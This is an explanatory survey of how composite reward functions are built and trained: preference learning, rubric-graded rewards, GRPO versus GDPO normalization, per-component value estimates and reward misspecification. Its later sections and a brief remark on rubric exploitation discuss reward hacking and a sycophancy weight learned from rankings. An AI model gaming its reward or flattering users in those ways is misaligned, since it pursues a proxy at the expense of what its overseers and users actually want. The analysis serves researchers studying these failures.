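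Bıyık and colleagues instead look for questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person would be confident of. In simulations and a user study, this produced easier questions and faster learning than the usual method of ruling out as many weights as possible. They also assign each question a penalty and stop when none is worth asking. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that letting people answer "about equal" consistently reduced wrong answers.

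People also disagree with one another. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people answered 150 questions about a simulated driving task and another 150 about tossing an object. Their preferences fell into two groups for driving and four for tossing, so an average of the groups' weights might not suit anyone.

What people see can also affect their answers. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short animations of a robot, each shown with its total reward above it. In some comparisons, most people chose the animation with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The paper treats this as a gap between the reward and human judgment. The reward could lack a component for graceful movement, or the way the robot moved could have distracted people from what mattered.

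### Rubrics for grading language models

No program can fully check a language model's answer to a question such as how to treat a patient. Developers increasingly grade such answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model, called the judge, checks one by one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores. This reward has the same form as the taxi's, except that the criteria can change with every question.

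In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions, based on a reference answer. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9. The reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

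One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3. An answer that gets the dose wrong but meets the other six scores 4.3/5.3, or 81%, although under the instructions for writing the rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid. Two of the criteria also overlap: one rewards explaining that a partial dose avoids the complications of correcting too fast, and the other penalizes answers that don't mention those risks. A single sentence can satisfy both and earn 1.6 points, while the correct dose earns 1.

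A gate would prevent the first problem. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a response that falls into a listed pitfall loses credit for its final answer and for all other criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge used the whole rubric to give one rating from 1 to 10, instead of computing a fixed sum. On HealthBench, a test with doctor-written rubrics, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher than models trained on ratings made without a rubric. Much of the benefit may come from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer but no rubric raised the score to 31.7%. Using rubrics written from reference answers raised it to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics written by people.

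Removing the importance labels changed the model's score only slightly, from 37.2% with the full rubrics to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, also found that the choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. Their method splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers satisfy, since it does little to distinguish them. It discards near-duplicates and criteria that favor a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. Finally, it reduces the weights of criteria that tend to agree, much as a doctor shouldn't count two blood tests for inflammation as independent evidence. They tested GPT-4o as the judge on 350 pairs of answers:

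| Rubric | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% |
| Improved criteria, equal weights | 70.0% |
| Improved criteria, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4% |
| Improved criteria, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% |

A careless rubric did worse than chance. Adjusting the weights for overlap gained 3.3 percentage points over equal weights, or about 12 of the 350 pairs.

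Differences in how a judge scores each criterion can also make the criteria count more or less than their stated weights. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study judges that give each criterion a continuous score. A criterion's effective weight is its stated weight times the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that satisfy it and answers that don't. If the gap is 30 for one criterion and 10 for another, the first counts three times as much when their stated weights are equal.

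Rescaling the scores so that all the gaps are equal can make the judge's rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels, the share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's errors. Limiting how much any one criterion could separate two answers worked better. Even with a well-scaled reward, the learning algorithm can change how much each component counts in training.

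Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. They treat the criteria like exam questions of varying difficulty and infer the overall quality that best explains which ones an answer satisfied, so two answers with the same points can get different rewards. The method beat the points total by 1.7 percentage points across four datasets, with one training run per method. It assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality, an assumption that wouldn't hold for the taxi, where a faster ride is often rougher.

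### Fitted weights can inherit unwanted preferences

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to derive a much larger rubric of 329 criteria from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. A higher score on a criterion must always mean more of one behavior, so excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback are separate criteria. A weighted sum can then penalize both, which it couldn't do with a single scale from harsh to soft.

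They fitted weights for 89 of the criteria to rankings that three language models were supposed to base on the constitution. For Google's Gemma, the weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this weight and change it to a penalty. After training, the model's rating of a poem depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it. They also tried fixing each weight's sign in advance, so that the rankings determined only its size.

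Changing one weight sometimes affected more than one behavior. A higher weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful, whereas changing the weights on political arguments had little effect on harmfulness. In these experiments, the models learned to imitate the highest-reward answers from a fixed collection. Under reinforcement learning, a model could search for new answers that exploit the rubric.

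### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write a reward as code. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes three earlier systems. Text2Reward turns a goal in everyday language into Python code, which a person helps revise. Eureka generates many versions and improves them through an evolutionary search, while REvolve uses human feedback. According to the paper, all three treat a task as a whole, which makes the code complex. Its own method has the language model divide the task into short subtasks instead.

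*ERFSL* (2026) has a language model write one component for each of the user's requirements and tests each component separately. It then tries five sets of weights that put the components on a similar scale, and the language model suggests changes after reading a summary of the training results. Starting the search from a similar scale is convenient, but it doesn't show which requirement matters most.

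Automatic tests catch only some errors. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) checks that the reward code runs and returns the right type of output, so a function that rewarded the taxi for every hard brake would pass.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested how well a language model can write a whole reward from a description. They used simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and highway traffic, each with two known rewards to recover. They scored each written reward by how closely its ranking of 500 trajectories matched the known reward's, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

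A realistic description led to a score of 0.94 when the goal was simply to maximize average traffic speed, but only 0.27 when the goal was to give insulin in a way that minimized several health risks. A far more detailed description, which another language model wrote after reading the known reward's code, scored no better, at 0.21.

Their own method first has two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a small set of components. It then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two components, and fits the weights to preferences between them. When a language model supplied these preferences from the same realistic description, the insulin score rose from 0.27 to 0.85. The description evidently contained useful information about the trade-offs, which the model could apply when comparing two outcomes but could not turn directly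 into a formula. On a traffic task that balanced speed against safe distances, however, the method did worse than direct prompting with the realistic description.

These scores are averages of three runs, and some varied widely between runs. No people answered the questions. Some of the invented outcomes may be physically impossible, and a doctor might not be able to say which of two impossible treatment records is better.

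## How learning algorithms combine the components

Well-chosen weights set how much of one component the agent should give up for another. Training can still produce a different trade-off because learning algorithms convert the reward into a measure of how much better one choice was than another. During this conversion, some algorithms rescale the components or predict each one's future total separately.

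### Grading answers against one another

Developers often train language models on composite rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often between 4 and 16. GRPO then converts each answer's total reward $R_j$ into an advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

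GRPO calculates the mean and standard deviation over the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. An advantage further from zero has a stronger effect. Because GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group, it doesn't have to learn a value function.

Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for a short one, and the model writes two answers. If their totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that this loses information, because an answer that is better on both components should be reinforced more strongly than an answer that is better on one.

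Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each component within the group before adding:

$$A_j = w_1\,\frac{R_{1,j} - \text{mean}(R_1)}{\text{std}(R_1)} + \dots + w_k\,\frac{R_{k,j} - \text{mean}(R_k)}{\text{std}(R_k)}$$

If all the answers tie on a component, it contributes 0. A last step rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions, so that they don't grow with the number of components. Before that step, the two methods give these advantages:

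| Totals of the two answers | Where they differ | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | One component | ±0.707 | ±0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | Both components, with the same answer ahead | ±0.707 | ±1.414 |
| 1 and 1 | Both components, with a different answer ahead on each | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues also describe three answers that each have a total reward of 1, because the first two satisfy one component and the third satisfies the other. They say GDPO gives these answers nonzero advantages. With equal weights, however, the advantages are zero, because the second component always equals 1 minus the first, so the normalized scores cancel.

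Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also separate the first two rows, at ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tried this when training a small model to call software tools. The model never learned the required format this way, but it used the format correctly 76.3% of the time with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. GDPO also had the highest accuracy, 32.8% against 30.2% for GRPO. But the correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and the format score only from 0 to 1. Normalizing them separately put them on the same scale, which probably made format count for more than in the plain sum. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of distinguishing (0, 1) from (0, 2).

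### What normalization does to the weights

Separate normalization does change the weights in effect. Within a group, dividing component $i$ by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ is the same as replacing its weight $w_i$ with $w_i/\sigma_i$. Take four answers and equal weights on correctness and brevity:

| Answer | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
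| Wrong but short | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Only one answer is correct while two are short, so correctness has the smaller standard deviation and counts for more after separate normalization. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper about training models to caption images, proves that separate normalization can give different advantages to answers with equal totals. The paper treats this as a benefit, since GRPO's advantages don't reflect which components an answer satisfied. But a designer who chose equal weights has decided that the first three answers are equally good.

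Here the change favors correctness, which many designers would welcome. It can also favor brevity over correctness. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, one of the correct answers is too long, and the other 15 answers are short. The designer has cut the weight on brevity to 0.5 so that correctness comes first. Under the stated reward, the long correct answer scores 1 and a short wrong one scores 0.5. GRPO preserves that order, with advantages of 0.06 and −0.94. GDPO reverses it, with −0.91 for the long correct answer and −0.84 for each short wrong one. Because almost every answer is short, brevity has a small standard deviation, so the one failure counts heavily.

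These standard deviations differ between questions and change as the model improves, so no fixed set of weights describes what the model is learning to trade off.

Before GDPO, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) also proposed normalizing each component separately, though without weights or the batch step. The paper proves that if the components are uncorrelated, GRPO's advantage has a correlation of $\sigma_i/\sigma$ with component $i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the component's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is that of the total. For two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on training. After separate normalization, each of $k$ components has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.71 for two.

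In one experiment, researchers trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. GRPO raised it from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and in one example the model rewrote a sentence in simple English instead of translating it into Japanese. A language model acting as judge preferred the GRPO translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When each score was normalized separately, both rose slightly and the judge preferred the new translations 68.8% of the time.

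Another test by Ichihara and colleagues is less informative. An agent chose among 50 options and received three rewards, one of which was far noisier than the others. Normalizing each reward separately did best, as expected when the component with the largest variance is mostly noise. But when a component varies widely because the answers differ widely, shrinking it discards useful information.

Normalizing each component separately is useful because units no longer matter. Recording the taxi's rides in seconds instead of minutes would leave its training unchanged. But if a designer multiplies a component by a weight before normalizing it, the division removes the weight. GDPO avoids this by applying weights afterward.

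Separate normalization can also magnify differences that hardly matter. If a judge rates the clarity of four answers at 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the normalized scores are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The answers would get the same normalized scores for correctness if only the last one were correct, so a difference of 0.01 in clarity counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO. All else equal, a lower bound on the error in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound. When components are normalized separately, low variance in any one of them can cause this problem.

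### Cutting a weight or adding a condition

Liu and colleagues tested how well weights control a model with 7 billion parameters, a version of DeepSeek-R1, that they trained on competition mathematics. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model got 55.4% on the AIME, an American competition exam, and 85.6% of its answers were over the limit. They varied the weight on length, and in some runs they paid the length reward only for correct answers:

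| Length reward | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: overlong | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: overlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Weight 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Weight 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Weight 1, correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight 0.25, correct answers only | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

When the length reward has a weight of 1, a long correct answer and a short wrong one earn the same total reward. At a weight of 0.5, the long correct answer earns more, so the combined reward favors correctness over length. Yet halving the weight barely changed the share of overlong answers. Liu and colleagues explain that the model learns the easier component first, whatever the weights. When they trained a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell.

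GRPO's normalization may also contribute. When a question is so hard that every answer is wrong, or so easy that every answer is correct, the total rewards differ only in the length term. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the length weight, so a weight of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. A smaller weight can therefore make a difference only on questions where some answers are correct and others are wrong.

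Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct removes the incentive to shorten wrong answers. At a weight of 1, the reward is then 2 for a short correct answer, 1 for a long correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer. With GDPO, this change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The exam has only 30 questions, so the gain is less than one and a half more correct answers per exam, averaged over 16 attempts at each question. Across all five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%.

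Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose of the limit. If another program cuts off every answer at 4,000 tokens, the unconditional reward may be preferable. The model trained without the condition also does better on the AIME under the original reward with a weight of 1, averaging $0.531 + 0.998 = 1.53$ against 1.45 for the conditional model. So the condition mostly changed the goal rather than improving training toward the old one. At a weight of 0.25, however, the conditional model from the fourth row scores 0.80, against 0.79 for the model trained on that reward, which shows that training on a different reward can work about as well as training on the intended one.

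Liu and colleagues also report that the effects of the weights become more predictable once the length reward is conditional. Their GRPO results support this. As the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the share of overlong AIME answers rose from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2%. With GDPO, however, the weight gave little control over the share, which rose from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then hardly changed.

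### How GDPO has done elsewhere

In the original paper, GDPO's advantage over GRPO narrowed when the reward had more components. On four sets of programming problems, with rewards for passing tests, brevity and bug-free code, the two methods' pass rates differed by at most 0.7 percentage points. GDPO's share of overlong answers was 3 to 4 percentage points lower, and it produced slightly fewer bugs.

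*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on a programming reward with seven components. Several of the components form a chain, since a program has to compile before it can run and run before it can pass its tests. For the three smaller models, GRPO and GDPO had nearly equal averages over four tests. The smallest model, for example, averaged 25.96% with GRPO and 25.95% with GDPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.6% before training, 47.3% after GRPO and 48.9% after GDPO.

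Their own method, CorrGRPO, keeps the weighted total in the numerator, so the stated weights still determine which answers in a group are favored. In the denominator, it replaces the standard deviation of the total with the square root of the sum of all the correlations between components. It did better than both other methods at every model size, reaching 51.5% with the largest. Yet in the example with two answers, it gives ±0.5 both when the totals are 0 and 1 and when they are 0 and 2. Since CorrGRPO beat the method designed to distinguish these cases without distinguishing them itself, it is doubtful that GRPO performs worse because it fails to distinguish them.

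A comparison by Liang and colleagues, who advocate mixing policies, raises the same doubt. Their formula for GDPO does the final rescaling within each question's group instead of across the batch. This turns ±1.414 back into ±0.707, so they tested separate normalization without the distinction that motivated it. Correct formatting on a tool-calling test still reached 93.8%, compared with 64.4% for GRPO. On science questions, their version beat GRPO by 3.5 points with one model, tied with another and trailed by 0.7 points with a third. The large formatting gain suggests that changing the components' effective weights matters more than preserving the size of the gap.

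*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a more favorable result in image generation. Training only for faithfulness to the prompt made images less appealing by a standard preference score, and training only for that score made them less faithful. GDPO improved both, and it improved faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone did. The paper had found the weights of a plain sum extremely hard to tune with two components of very different scales.

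The most negative results for GDPO are in *What Broke & Why*, which records four failed attempts to use it or a variant. None beat a single reward in which the secondary components depended on correctness. The first attempt normalized five components, and *What Broke & Why* attributes its failure to dilution of the correctness signal. This is consistent with a result from Ichihara and colleagues, which implies that five uncorrelated components would each have a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. The other failures are weaker evidence, because one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the implementation may have been at fault. Liang and colleagues also saw dilution. As they added format and length to a correctness reward, correctness clearly dropped under GDPO but stayed fairly stable under GRPO.

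There is little theory to settle the matter. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (Adams, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on GRPO's convergence that gets looser with more components and tighter with more answers per question. But the dependence on the number of components comes from an assumption about noise, so the theorem doesn't establish it.

Whether to normalize each component separately depends on where the weights came from. If they are exchange rates that passengers or users agreed to, separate normalization overrides them. If nobody knows the components' scales and all of them matter about equally, separate normalization is a reasonable default. When one component has no value without another, making its reward conditional on the other is safer than adding the two, with or without separate normalization.

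### A value estimate for each component

Many algorithms for robots and games learn Q-values instead of comparing groups of answers. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ if the agent then follows policy $\pi$. An agent can learn a separate Q-value for each component, and for a fixed policy these add up exactly:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = w_1Q_1^\pi(s,a) + \dots + w_kQ_k^\pi(s,a)$$

They add up for the same reason that the components' expected returns do.

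To learn these values, the agent applies the Bellman equation to each component:

$$Q_i^\pi(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. All components must use the same $a'$, because the taxi can take only one action at a time.

### Why the best values don't add up

Adding the components' estimates can overestimate the total return an agent can achieve if each estimate assumes the best future for its own component. Suppose an agent can end an episode in three ways, which give rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (6, 6) on two components with equal weights. It can also wait one step for no reward and then face the same choice. The discount factor is 0.9.

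The best choice is to end at once with (6, 6), for a total of 12. Waiting and then taking (6, 6) is worth $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$. Now consider each component's own optimal values:

| Action | Best value, component 1 | Best value, component 2 | Sum | True best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| End with (0, 10) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| End with (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
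| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 | 10.8 |

Waiting gets a value of 9 on the first component because the agent could take (10, 0) on the next step, and 9 on the second because it could take (0, 10), but it can't take both. No policy can achieve the sum of 18, but the agent waits because 18 is higher than 12. The numbers are the same on the next step, so it keeps waiting and never collects any reward.

When the weights are nonnegative, adding the components' optimal values can overestimate an action's value but never underestimate it. The sum is correct for actions that end the episode, because there are no later choices on which the components' optimal policies could differ. Any overestimates are therefore for actions that leave further choices. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that an earlier method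 called Hybrid Reward Architecture doesn't find the best overall policy because each of its value functions is optimal only for its own component.

The remedy is to evaluate every component under the agent's actual policy, improve that policy using the sum, and repeat. Even an agent that starts by waiting forever recovers this way. If it always waits, waiting is worth 0 on each component and ending with (6, 6) is worth 12 in total, so the agent switches to ending. Under the new policy, waiting is worth 5.4 on each component, or 10.8 in total, which is still less than 12, so the agent does not switch back.

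### Using the separate values to find faults

MacGlashan and colleagues added a separate value estimate for each reward component to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. They did this mainly to help designers diagnose problems. When an agent with a single value function performs badly, the designer sees only that the total is low. Separate estimates let the designer compare each prediction with the reward the agent later received from that component.

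In a simulated moon landing, the agent's predictions were accurate for most reward components, but its prediction for the landing bonus stayed flat near the end of the episode. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the bonus, and the agent's observations didn't change during the wait, so it couldn't predict how soon the bonus would come. The predictions became much better when the observations included the time since the agent had stopped moving. The mismatch between prediction and return showed that the landing bonus wasn't Markov for the original observations.

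The same agent sometimes predicted a positive return from the crash penalty, which can only be negative. MacGlashan and colleagues forced that prediction to stay at or below 0. This made the estimates easier to interpret but didn't improve the agent's landings.

Their most useful example is a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. Early in training, it tended to stand still because its predicted reward for moving forward was near zero and the penalty for falling dominated its decisions. A robot that can barely walk falls far more often than it makes progress. They started the weight on the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, which increased early progress and sped up learning.

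To find the dominant component, the researchers measured each component's influence, meaning how much the agent's next action would shift if that component were removed. Since the Q-values add up, removing component $i$ subtracts only $w_iQ_i$, so its influence is proportional to its weight times how steeply $Q_i$ changes with the action. A component can be large and still have no influence. If every route out of the depot used the same 20 kWh, energy would lower every route's value by the same amount without affecting the taxi's choice. In the moon landing, the hints about position, angle and velocity still had a large influence at the end of training, which the researchers took as a possible sign that the agent relied on them too much.

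A simple version of the method, which estimates each component's value separately, did considerably worse than ordinary soft actor-critic across eight tasks. One cause was that it trained two value networks and used the lower estimate for each component, to avoid overestimating values. Suppose one network predicts 5 and 1 for two components and the other predicts 1 and 5. Both totals are 6, but taking the lower number for each component gives a total of 2. MacGlashan and colleagues corrected this by choosing the network with the lower total and using all of its estimates. They also added a way to balance conflicting updates to the shared network. With both changes, the method matched or slightly outperformed ordinary soft actor-critic.

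If the weights change, the value estimates for each component give the current policy's value under the new weights, but they don't predict what the agent would do after further training. They also don't directly help with GRPO, which has no value function to split.

### Introducing components in stages

Raising the penalty for falling gradually is a small case of a broader approach, in which the agent first learns the task and only later has to do it economically or smoothly. Freitag and colleagues, whose staged training helped robots with manipulation tasks, use the reward

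$$R_w = (1-w)\,R_{\text{base}} + w\,R_{\text{aux}}$$

where $w$, the weight on the auxiliary terms, stays at 0 until progress levels off and then rises to its final value. The agent stores both parts of the reward for every step, so it can rescore its early experience as the weight changes.

On a mobile robot that had to navigate to a goal, the same method raised the success rate from 52.4% to 65.8%. The exact timing of the switch to the full reward mattered little. Switching after 500,000 or a million steps worked about as well as waiting for a plateau, and switching at 250,000 steps, though somewhat too early, still beat training on the full reward throughout. Gradual and sudden transitions gave similar results.

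Staging doesn't change the final reward, so it can only help an agent reach behavior that this reward already favors. In the manipulation tasks, an auxiliary weight of 0.75 brought success close to 0% with or without stages, possibly because keeping still scores better than doing the task at this weight. If so, the designer would have to change the weight.

With one of the two learning algorithms, staged training of the mobile robot gave equal or better success rates but a slightly lower average reward. If the designer wants success, the reward ranked those policies in the wrong order. Staging doesn't always help. Freitag and colleagues cite a study of self-driving trucks in which introducing reward terms in three stages was largely ineffective. They found staging most useful when the robot could learn the task without the auxiliary terms, but those terms discouraged the exploration it needed.

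### Training for many weights at once

Nauman and colleagues train one agent on many sets of weights instead of changing the weights over time. The agent receives the weights as input along with the state. It always acts according to the original weights, but in half of its updates it rescores stored experience with each weight multiplied by a random factor between 0.25 and 4.

This improved performance on the original reward by about 10% across 23 control tasks. The extra rewards gave the agent more to learn from the same experience. A small network didn't benefit, presumably because it lacked the capacity to represent so many value functions. The agent also did considerably worse without information about which reward applied.

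A user can change the trained agent's behavior by changing the weights or other settings, without further training. On three tasks with adjustable targets, such as running speed, the agent's average score on alternative targets was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary agent. The score fell as the targets moved further from the original, because the agent had little experience of the behavior they required. Letting it explore under the varied rewards gave it broader experience but made it worse at the original task.

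Nauman and colleagues also trained agents on rewards borrowed from other tasks. The borrowed rewards that more often pulled the value network in the opposite direction from the original reward tended to help more, with a correlation of 0.51 over 48 pairs of tasks. This seems to contradict the argument of Liang and colleagues that conflicting rewards interfere with each other, but the two results may be compatible. An agent that knows which reward applies can learn a different response to each, whereas an agent trained on a sum has to settle on one.

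### Combining policies over several steps

Combining policies instead of rewards, as Liang and colleagues do, can reproduce the waiting problem. This happens in the three-ending example when the reference policy picks each of the four actions equally often and the penalty for drifting away from it has strength 1. The specialist for the first component chooses (10, 0) 88% of the time, waits 10% of the time and chooses (6, 6) less than 2% of the time. The other specialist does the same with (0, 10). Each waits fairly often because its highest-reward ending will still be available on the next step. Multiplying their probabilities gives a combined policy that waits 97% of the time.

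Adding rewards and multiplying policies matched exactly at the taxi's fork only because there was a single choice to make. With several steps, each specialist's probabilities depend on how that specialist would act later, but the combined policy will act differently.

Liang and colleagues' method reduces this risk because the combined policy generates the answers that all the specialists learn from. This resembles evaluating every component under the agent's actual policy. When each specialist learned from its own answers instead, accuracy on the tool-calling test fell from 53.5% to 52.5%, a small drop in the expected direction.

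A user can still adjust the balance after training. Correctness, format and length of reasoning each had their best result when the specialist for that component had a weight of 0.55 and the other two had 0.25 each. The method requires more computation because, with three components, the model has to process every token four times, once for each specialist and once for the shared policy that represents failure, although it can do so in parallel.

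## How composite rewards fail and how to check them

A learning algorithm can treat every component exactly as its designer intended and still produce a bad taxi, because the reward itself may be wrong. Such failures have five common causes, each with its own symptom:

| Cause | Taxi example | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| A component is missing | Nothing penalizes hard braking | Rides get rougher as the reward rises |
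| A component is a poor proxy | Hard brakes stand in for discomfort | Hard brakes fall, but complaints don't |
| An exchange rate is wrong | A crash costs as much as ten lost minutes | The taxi takes risks that no passenger would accept |
| The agent can earn a component without doing the task | Time at the charger earns points | That component rises while completed rides fall |
| Designers tuned the reward to one algorithm | The weights suit a single training program | Results drop when another program uses the same reward |

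In most of these cases the total reward keeps rising, so a designer who watches only the total won't notice.

### A missing component

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a language model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. When nothing in the reward discouraged wasted searches, the model sent far more queries than it needed, many of them nearly identical. The problem showed up as a rising search count with flat accuracy.

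Wasted searches are mostly a nuisance, but some omissions do much more damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a system that recommends videos. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but rewards only revenue and engagement because the other two are harder to measure. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

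| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designer | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing an incomplete reward improves outcomes at first but then makes them worse than they were at the start, so good early results are weak evidence that a reward is complete.

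Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss eventually exceeds any limit under five assumptions. People must always want more of every attribute, and the attributes must compete for a limited resource. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, as happens, for example, when each further gain is worth less and takes more of the resource. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and the agent must keep increasing its reward until it is as close as possible to the maximum. In the video example the loss is limited because reducing diversity below 0 would free no more attention.

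The theorem applies only to omitted attributes that compete with the rewarded ones. For example, a taxi's reward can safely leave out radio volume, since turning up the radio doesn't make the ride faster.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The agent could keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, but this is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. Or people could keep replacing the reward so that it always covers the attributes where improvement adds the most value for the resources used. In the video example, they would reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, then stop. The second remedy works only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

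### Which omissions are safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimizing an incomplete reward carries no risk at all. They call a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

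If there is no such pair, raising the proxy return can never lower the true one.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A reward that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any lead under this reward is at least 1 point, so counting the kitchen can at most turn it into a tie. If the reward also leaves out the bedroom, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic, worth 1 point, above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

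Rounding the weights carries a similar risk. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a reward of 1 for each room is still unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the same reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, even though those two rooms are worth only 2.5 points together.

Even a reward that omits only the kitchen becomes unsafe once the robot can act at random. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, its work is worth 1.5 points on average but earns a reward of only 0.5. If it cleans just the attic, its work is worth only 1 point but earns a higher reward of 1.

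Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can be random, a proxy that distinguishes any policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. To see why, suppose a taxi's reward leaves out hard braking. Two policies that take equally long and use equal energy tie on this reward, even if one brakes harder. A tiny change that makes the rougher policy faster puts it ahead, although passengers still prefer the smoother one. The result holds even among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

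By this standard almost every real reward is hackable, including many that work well. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy with a low reward would solve climate change, even though no robot would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Also, training on a hackable reward won't necessarily produce a harmful policy.

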